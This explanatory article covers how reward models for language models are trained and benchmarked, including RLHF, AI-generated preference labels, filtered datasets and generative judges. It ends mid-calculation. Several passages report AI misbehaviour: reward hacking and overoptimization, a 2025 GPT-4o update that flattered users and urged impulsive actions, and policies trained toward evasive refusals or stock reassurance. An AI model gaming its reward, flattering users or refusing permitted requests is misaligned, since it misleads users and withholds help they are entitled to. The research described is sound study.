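# Using language models to train better reward models, and building benchmarks to test them

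## What a reward model does and why its errors matter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates the answer's quality. Developers of large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, need one because no formula measures whether a summary is faithful or an explanation is clear, and people cannot read every answer produced during training. The reward model scores those answers instead, and the language model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce answers that score highly.

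The usual way of building and using a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and its environment supplies a number, the reward, for the results. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons instead. A person chose the better of two short stretches of the program's behaviour, and the program learned a reward function from these choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to 2011 and explains that it is appealing because hand-written reward functions are hard to get right and programs find loopholes in them, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points.

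### From prompts to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the whole procedure to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts, to get a starting policy.

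Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine sampled answers. Each ranking yields preference pairs made up of a chosen answer and a rejected one, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs. To build it, they copied a starting policy and replaced its last layer, which normally selects the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number.

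The last step needed no human labels. The policy answered a prompt, the reward model scored the whole answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model. In the 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

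The policy does not chase the score alone. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had earlier used much the same recipe to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

total reward = r − β · ln(p_trained / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, the two p's are the probabilities that the trained and the starting policy give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can reach overoptimization, where the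 score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Developers still train this way, often with a reward model someone else built. The open training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs. It scores every answer with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, and deducts points for length.

### Turning comparisons into scores

People supply choices, but the training algorithm needs numbers. The link between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise: the wider the gap, the more reliably people choose the stronger answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. The probability that a person prefers the chosen answer depends on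 the two scores like this:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln P

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0, so P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, so P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the average loss over all the pairs as low as possible.

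The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 1.0, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean that an answer is good. Both answers in a pair may be poor, and the loss only trains the model to score the better one higher. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the model as learning how to rank two options, not what makes a response good in an absolute sense. The loss also does not determine how scores compare across prompts, since adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

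A single score also forces answers into a consistent order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, notes that real preferences can be circular in this way, drift over time and depend on how the question is asked. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore a convenient approximation of human choice, and some error is present before training starts.

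### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number and writes no text. Developers train a generative reward model to write a judgement in words before it gives a score or a choice. A language-model judge is a general language model simply prompted to compare or grade answers. Lambert, like many writers, discusses the last two under one heading, but the training can matter a great deal. In creative-writing experiments for *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf model picked the preferred answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning on the judging task raised the figure to 83.2%.

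A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-N, a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Researchers also like this method for experiments because any gain or loss comes from the reward model's scores rather than the details of a training run.

Best-of-N and policy training both select answers for their high scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because it is a kind the reward model overrates, and searching harder finds more of both. Errors that look tolerable on a fixed set of answers can therefore cause serious problems once a policy is trained to raise its score.

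### Wrong labels and wrong generalisation

Some of these errors come from the labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If a share p of labellers sides with the majority on a pair, two labellers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. So even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual labeller's choice at most about 84% of the time. In cross-validation, the reward models in the study correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labellers.

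Two people can disagree about which answer is better without either being mistaken, since they may want different things. Different wants are less likely to explain why people disagree with themselves. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. Consistency was low where they had first called one answer only slightly better.

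Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the same weakness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice in 91% of those cases. One participant had chosen a sensible answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as “specific and accurate information”. The result suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that the label beside it is right. It does not measure how many real labels are wrong, because annotation companies do not secretly swap people's answers.

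To measure how much wrong labels hurt, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping a known share of the labels. With 10% flipped, accuracy on preference pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping labels on the closest pairs did far more harm than flipping the same number on clear ones, which matters because people are least consistent on close calls. With half the labels flipped, best-of-N selection from up to 64 answers did no better than picking at random, even though the faulty model's own scores kept rising with N. Wu judged the answers in this last test with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, not with human raters, so the result measures lost agreement with the original data.

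Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with than random ones, because collecting more labels does not average them out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many annotations record no real opinion, and that the resulting inconsistency is biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

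The other source of error is that a reward model trains on a limited number of pairs and has to apply what it learned to answers it has never seen. It may learn the wrong rule even if every label is right. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking labellers to make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edits made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, because it had partly learned that longer is better. A length deduction like the one in *Rufus-Air* works against this sort of bias.

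Training the policy makes such mistakes more likely to appear. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that as the policy changes, its answers move away from those in the preference data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The two kinds of error can also make each other worse. In Wu's experiment, the link between score and length grew stronger as the labels got worse, so that a model trained on pure noise still ranked answers partly by length. The two kinds of error still need different remedies, because better labels don't help a reward model that draws the wrong rule from good ones, and a more capable reward model may learn the mistakes in bad labels more faithfully.

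### Preference and correctness

Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is supposed to record, which might be what people prefer, what an AI judge prefers, or what is correct.

Suppose a shop owner asks three AI agents which of two discounts raised sales more, one that ran in December or one that ran in March. The first agent writes twenty pages with attractive charts but ignores the effect of Christmas shopping. The second makes an arithmetic error, but writes in a style close to that of the language model judging the reports. The third accounts for the season and gets the right answer in a page and a half. People may well prefer the first report and the language-model judge the second, while the third would score best on a check of its method. Three reward models, each fitted perfectly to one of these sources of labels, would train a policy to write three different kinds of report.

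The example is invented, but studies have found similar biases. In *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on data-science tasks, human voters and language-model judges disagreed on roughly a third of the pairs. People chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with an average of 57.6% for the judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that language-model judges favour text they produced themselves, perhaps because it is familiar to them. It also cites a study in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, so the level of agreement depends heavily on the task.

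Users of commercial products can also approve of poor answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said the changes “weakened the influence of our primary reward signal”, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. People do not always reward flattery, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), two sets of human preference data often favoured the answer that validated the user more, while a third often penalised it.

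People's preferences also depend on what they are told to look for. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Correctness is a steadier target when a program can check it, for instance by running unit tests on code, but many requests can't be checked this way. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data as coming from human rankings, language-model judgements and automatic checks. A claim that one reward model is more accurate than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these sources the labels came from.

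RLHF keeps the reward model separate from the policy, so developers can improve and test the reward model on its own. Work on reward models therefore aims to improve their scores using language models, and to build tests that measure the scores' accuracy.

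## Training reward models on preference labels written by language models

Comparing answers is the slow and expensive part of RLHF, but a language model can do it instead of a person. Researchers call the model's labels AI feedback, and they call the procedure, which is otherwise the same as RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

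### How a language model labels a pair

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). To train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, they showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle such as “Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?” The prompt stopped just before the verdict, so they could read the probabilities the model gave to “(A)” and “(B)” as the next piece of text. They scaled these probabilities to add up to one and used them as the label. If the model gives 0.60 to A and 0.20 to B, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B.

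The loss for a pair with a soft label like this is:

loss = −q · ln P − (1 − q) · ln(1 − P)

Here q is the probability the label gives to A, and P is the probability implied by the reward model's two scores. The loss is lowest when P equals q, so a 75% label pulls the gap between the scores towards ln(0.75/0.25), which is 1.10. A 100% label keeps pushing the scores apart without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. When they let the labelling model reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, because the written reasoning usually made its choice clear already. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41, made the trained policy's answers less extreme.

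People control this process through the principles. The researchers wrote 16 of them, the "constitution" of the title, and drew one at random for each comparison. This gave a more robust reward model than using a single principle. A developer can change which responses the labels favour by rewriting a principle instead of collecting tens of thousands of new human judgements. Bai and colleagues also hoped that AI feedback would eventually help people supervise systems that match or exceed human abilities.

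The first RLAIF system trained its reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged its policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. This result doesn't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the people who labelled the older human data had tended to reward evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objections. When trained for too long, the policy that used AI labels could also answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as “you are valid, valued, and cared for”.

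### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues at Google made the missing direct comparison between human labels and labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. For each of three tasks, they trained one reward model on each set of labels, then trained a small policy against each reward model. They asked PaLM 2 about every pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results, because language models can favour an answer for its position. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

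In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicted. The policy columns give the share of comparisons won against the starting policy, except in the last row, where they give the share of answers that people judged harmless.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
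| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, but the policies trained with them did about as well on two tasks and better on the third. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the test, because its held-out labels came from the same annotators' datasets as the human training labels. For summaries, using a more detailed labelling prompt with written reasoning lowered the reward model's accuracy from 77.9% to 74.2% but produced a better policy.

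Some of the gains came from length, since both kinds of training made summaries longer. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates fell to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels. The correction hardly changed the comparison between the two.

Lee and colleagues also trained a summary reward model on human and AI labels together. The policy trained with it beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. So AI labels could replace human ones on these tasks, but adding them to human labels brought no measurable benefit. The tasks were short summaries and chats, and the model that produced the AI labels is now several generations old.

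How the labeller is asked still matters with newer models. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested two ways of getting AI labels against existing human choices. The labels matched human choices more often when a language model scored each answer separately, and the higher score won, than when it chose between the two answers. This may be partly because an answer scored alone has no position in a pair to influence the label.

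### Random errors and shared errors

A less accurate set of labels can still train a good policy if its errors are of the right sort. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With many labels, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls the gap between the two scores towards ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Now suppose a careless labeller flips 10% of the labels at random. A label favours A if it started that way and survived, or if it started as B and got flipped:

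0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

The gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, but A still scores higher. More generally, if a share p of people prefer A and a share e of labels flip, the share q of labels that favour A follows this rule:

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 0.5)

Random flips therefore shrink a majority but cannot reverse it while e is below one half. At one half, the labels carry no information about the preference, which fits Wu's finding that best-of-N selection became no better than chance once half the labels were wrong. With only 10% of labels flipped, a narrow majority's lead shrinks by a fifth, and a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels to detect it with the same confidence. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so the reward model has to average labels across similar pairs.

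The result is different if the errors all favour the same answer. Suppose B is the longer answer, and in 40% of cases the labeller picks the longer answer without reading either. Only the other 60% of labels reflect what people prefer, so the share favouring A is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%. The fitted gap is now −0.08, so B scores higher. Flipping 40% of the labels at random would have left 56% in favour of A. The length-biased labeller changes only 32% of the labels, yet it reverses the ranking. If the same bias affects thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to treat length as quality, however many labels there are.

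The strongest reason to worry about AI labels is that one language model may repeat the same mistake on every pair, whereas a large group of human annotators has varied habits. Lee and colleagues warned that RLAIF could pass the labelling model's biases into the preference data and that training could then amplify them. They recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

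But human labels have shared biases too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses what happens when annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with the views in a prompt over true answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation could systematically distort labels. As the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests, a reward model can also inherit biases from the language model it was built on, and relabelling the data may not remove these.

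Developers can reduce the effect of a shared bias once they know of it. If labellers tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, showing the answers in random order makes the resulting label errors close to random. Using several labellers can help when their biases differ. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tested how well language models predict the views of different groups of people, mixing models from different families consistently reduced error, especially for large models. Mixing small or mid-sized models did no better than using the best single one.

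*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines many AI labels with a few reliable human ones. The idea is to estimate how far off the AI labels are on the human-labelled examples, and use that estimate to correct what the model learns from the other AI labels. The correction can only be as good as the human labels, and it may miss biases that appear only in kinds of prompt that the human labels don't cover.

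### Skywork-Reward-V2

The best-documented open pipeline of this mixed kind produced Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that *Rufus-Air* uses. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. Adding more of this data did not help by itself. A reward model trained on a combination of the popular public datasets averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks (sets of test cases with known labels), while the best single dataset gave 69.4. The researchers therefore focused on selecting and correcting pairs.

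The researchers began with about a million pairs and ran eight rounds of training and labelling. People labelled a small "gold" set, using search engines and language models to verify facts and run code but making the final judgement themselves. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold set. For every gold pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, they fetched fewer as its confidence rose, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. This concentrated the AI labelling on the reward model's weak spots. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs by vote, after seeing similar examples that people had already labelled.

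Humans did not check the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the current reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair could be kept unchanged. If not, the researchers used language models to choose the label, again giving them human-labelled examples. They also filtered the pairs with a separate reward model trained only on human-checked data. This left 26 million pairs, on which they trained eight scalar reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

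Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. Their labels were a tiny share of the data, but the experiments suggest that they accounted for much of the improvement. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. When the language models were shown similar human-labelled pairs, their filtering led to a score 0.9 points higher than when they worked unaided. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance scored 83.0, compared with 74.5 for one that used only language models and the current reward model.

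Human labels helped much less when annotators worked without assistance. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the starting model's score by just 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. Notes written by language models about the type of task and the qualities to look for raised the score to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2.

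In another test, Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold set in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals. On objective questions, the labels matched 75% of the time for language models alone, 81% for people without AI tools, and 93% for language models guided by human examples. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The comparison favours the guided models because the people who made the gold labels had also used language models.

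The labelling models were also better judges than the 0.1-point gain implies. When Liu and colleagues used all of them together to judge the benchmarks, the group averaged 86.0, about the same as the main 8-billion-parameter reward model's 85.8. One likely reason for the contrast is that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, whereas many public pairs were extremely ambiguous, such as two answers that both asked the user for clarification and differed only in wording. The group also included stronger models that the researchers had added only in the final stage, and cost kept them from using the latest reasoning models for all of the labelling. The failure of AI-only labelling in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would do.

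The finished reward model scored well above earlier open ones. The previous best, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 across the seven benchmarks. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 75.2, though it scored lower than the previous best on two of them. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model also gave better results in training. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat quality when trained with it, compared with 34.4 when trained with a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the previous Skywork generation.

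### Pairs made by spoiling an answer

A developer can create a preference label without asking a model which answer is better, by making one answer worse on purpose. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of four training sources for *RightDiff* (2026), pairs each correct program with a version that had bugs put into it. Surface clues, such as comments about the error, were removed. Otherwise, a reward model could learn to look for the comments and never learn to recognise the bug.

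The labels in such pairs are easy to produce and almost certainly correct, since the developer knows which version has the bug. But the pairs teach only the flaws that someone thought to insert, and a policy may make quite different mistakes. They also cover little of what users ask for. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on Code-Preference-Pairs alone, it averaged 61.6 on their seven benchmarks, well below the 69.4 from the best public mixture. Such pairs work better when mixed with other data, and *RightDiff* combines them with data on conversation and mathematics.

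### Labels from users' reactions

People also judge answers without being asked. A user who writes “that's wrong, the function should return a list” has labelled the previous answer. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on such reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The language model only has to recognise the judgement the user has already made.

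In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers had an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and told it to choose the neutral middle level when the evidence was weak. They recovered about 12,000 more positive examples from neutral messages that were close in topic and time to a positive one, and discarded the other neutral messages. This left 186,000 answers with a label from 1 to 4.

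Each of these labels describes a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry loss, which needs pairs, cannot be used. The reward model learns to predict the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is one plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike scores learned from pairs, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with two 70-billion-parameter reward models and with the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same base, Qwen3-8B. Peng and colleagues did not test against that Skywork model; its scores come from Liu and colleagues. RewardBench is an older general test, RM-Bench Hard contains pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, and JudgeBench tests correctness on difficult questions.

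| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 47.8 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 70.1 | 73.4 |

WildReward beats the much larger models where style can mislead a reward model, perhaps because users complain about long answers that are wrong. It trails them on RewardBench and does not beat the better of the two on JudgeBench. The Skywork model is clearly stronger overall, but it and WildReward score almost the same on RM-Bench Hard, even though WildReward was trained on 186,000 labels and the Skywork model on 26 million pairs.

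A few consistent errors in labels based on users' reactions can also do a lot of damage. People often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter version without this step, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was the better choice, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests that deserved an answer, so the model had learned to score refusals lower in general.

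Other quirks do average out. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on reactions from ten times as many users performed better. But averaging won't remove a taste that most users share, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a reason for concern. If people reward answers partly for agreeing with them, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as in every WildChat conversation.

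Careless users are easier to filter out. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses people's side-by-side choices between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model more often, while those who click at random should split evenly, so a user's record indicates whether to keep their labels. This filter removes random clicking, but a user who reliably prefers the flattering answer could still pass it.

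## Reward models that write a judgement before giving a score

A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single step. If a user asks for an advertisement of at most 100 characters, the model can't work through a count before scoring, so its score depends on patterns that usually go with good answers. A generative reward model can write out the count first and then decide. The two main ways to train such a model are to have it imitate good critiques and then learn to predict a score from them, and to use reinforcement learning to reward it whenever its final choice matches a preference label.

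### Learning from filtered critiques

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) was an early attempt to train reward models on critiques written by a language model. But critiques from a stronger model are expensive, and the developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Critic-RM, a system in which a model learns from its own critiques instead.

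The first stage produces and filters the critiques. For each answer in a set of preference pairs, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen answer's average score was higher than the rejected answer's, on the assumption that a good critique should lead to the labelled preference. They then improved the remaining critiques, either by having the model summarise each answer's ten or by having it grade them and keeping the best two.

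In the second stage, the model learns to write critiques and to score answers, using a weighted loss:

loss = λ · critique loss + (1 − λ) · preference loss

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed on each answer with its critique attached. Training goes through the data twice. In the first pass, λ is 1, so the model trains only on writing critiques. In the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 and the model learns to score. The order matters because models benefit from repeated training on varied critiques but tend to overfit preference labels after one pass. Reversing the order or keeping λ constant gave worse results. The finished model writes a critique of a new answer, then outputs a score based on both.

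On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6 with summarised critiques and 90.5 with ranked ones, while a standard reward model with the same base and training data scored 86.4. The paper's headline gain of 3.7% to 7.3% combines two comparisons. In relative terms, Critic-RM beat the standard reward model by 3.7% to 4.7% and a much larger Llama model prompted as a judge by 6.2% to 7.3%. The comparison with the standard reward model is the better measure of what critiques add, but even that gain may come partly from the filter, since removing the noisy pairs also improved the standard reward model.

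Critiques helped most when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, Critic-RM scored 87.7 and the standard model scored 81.5. Critic-RM's 87.7 was also higher than the standard model's score with all the data.

One test case shows how a critique can change a score. The prompt asked for a time when the writer had to make a difficult decision. The better answer described a decision to extend a construction deadline, while the worse one told a polished story about fixing a software bug. The standard reward model gave the better answer 0.27 and the worse one 0.56. Critic-RM wrote in its critique that the worse answer described solving a problem rather than making a decision, and it scored the better answer 0.97 and the worse one 0.07.

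### Reinforcement learning on the final choice

A model that imitates critiques also picks up their bad habits. Reinforcement learning needs no example critiques, only preference labels, and the reward can be very simple:

reward = 1 if the choice matches the label, 0 if it does not

Most of these projects use a training algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of judgements for the same pair and compares each one's reward with the group's:

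advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and judgements with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight judgements are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgement has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages. If all eight judgements are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

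*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company DeepSeek, describes how this approach was used to train DeepSeek-GRM. The model first writes criteria suited to the prompt, called principles, then critiques the answers against them and scores each from 1 to 10. In a pilot test, principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself did not improve its accuracy on difficult chat questions. But when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, the accuracy of a smaller model, Gemma-2-27B, rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. The filter used the test labels, so the pilot shows only that good principles help, and the model still had to learn to write them.

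The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two steps. The first is fine-tuning on sampled judgements. The researchers discarded judgements with the wrong result and all judgements for prompts the model always got right. They also sampled some judgements with the best answer revealed in the prompt, to get correct examples for difficult cases, but these sometimes skipped the analysis. The second step is reinforcement learning. The reward is +1 if the answer labelled best gets the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, its score has to equal the correct score to earn the +1.

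DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 69.9 over four sets of test questions, compared with 68.6 for a scalar model built from the same base and compatible data. Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average fell to 67.5. The two models differed more on some individual tasks. The scalar model scored higher on questions with checkable answers (66.7 to 59.8), while DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on RMB, a broad benchmark (69.0 to 57.9).

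RM-R1 and J1, also from 2025, use reinforcement learning to encourage longer reasoning before the choice. They need much less data than DeepSeek-GRM. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 9,000 fine-tuning examples and 64,000 reinforcement-learning examples for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, compared with 1.2 million and 237,000, respectively, for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM.

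Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, used even less data. To get Llama-3.1-8B to write judgements thousands of tokens long instead of hundreds (a token is a word or part of one), they had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge each of 10,000 human-labelled pairs ten times. They kept the longest correct judgement for each pair and dropped the pairs that had none, which left about 6,000 examples. They trained the Llama model to imitate these, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Another version also predicted how strong the preference was, on a scale from −3 to 3. It received 1 for the exact value and 0.5 for picking the right answer with the wrong strength.

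On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small errors and ignores style, Think-RM scored 75.1. A scalar model trained on the same pairs scored 68.3, and a generative model trained to imitate short human explanations scored 67.8. Think-RM had already reached 75.2 after learning to imitate long judgements, so the later reinforcement learning did not produce this gain. Reinforcement learning did shorten the average judgement from 3,229 tokens to 1,799, and it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.5% on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

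The table compares these models with a Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected most of the scores in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. The Think-RM scores come from Hong and colleagues, and the JudgeBench score for RM-R1 comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
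| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | 88.5 | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| J1-70B | Generative | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| Think-RM-8B | Generative | 86.4 | 75.1 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

The scalar model is competitive with generative models several times its size, but training it took 26 million carefully filtered pairs. Written reasoning seems to partly substitute for data. The base model already contains a good deal of information about what makes an answer correct, and a few thousand examples may be enough to train it to use that information when judging.

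Longer judgements can lower accuracy on some kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues tested broad judgements, which merge the criteria from several sampled judgements, and deep judgements, in which the model solves the task itself before judging the answers. Training a model to imitate broad judgements rather than ordinary ones raised accuracy by 1.1 points on questions of preference but lowered it by 2.0 on questions of correctness. Deep judgements lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on preference and raised it by 0.6 on correctness. A model that learned to use breadth for preference and depth for correctness improved on both, by 1.8 and 1.3 points. After further training with reinforcement learning, the depth-only model beat the ordinary one on both kinds of question.

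### Voting over several judgements

A generative reward model samples its text at random, so it can reach different conclusions about the same pair of responses. A developer can have it judge the pair several times and take the majority choice. A scalar model gives the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing.

Suppose each judgement is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. With five judgements, the majority is right if at least three are:

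10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

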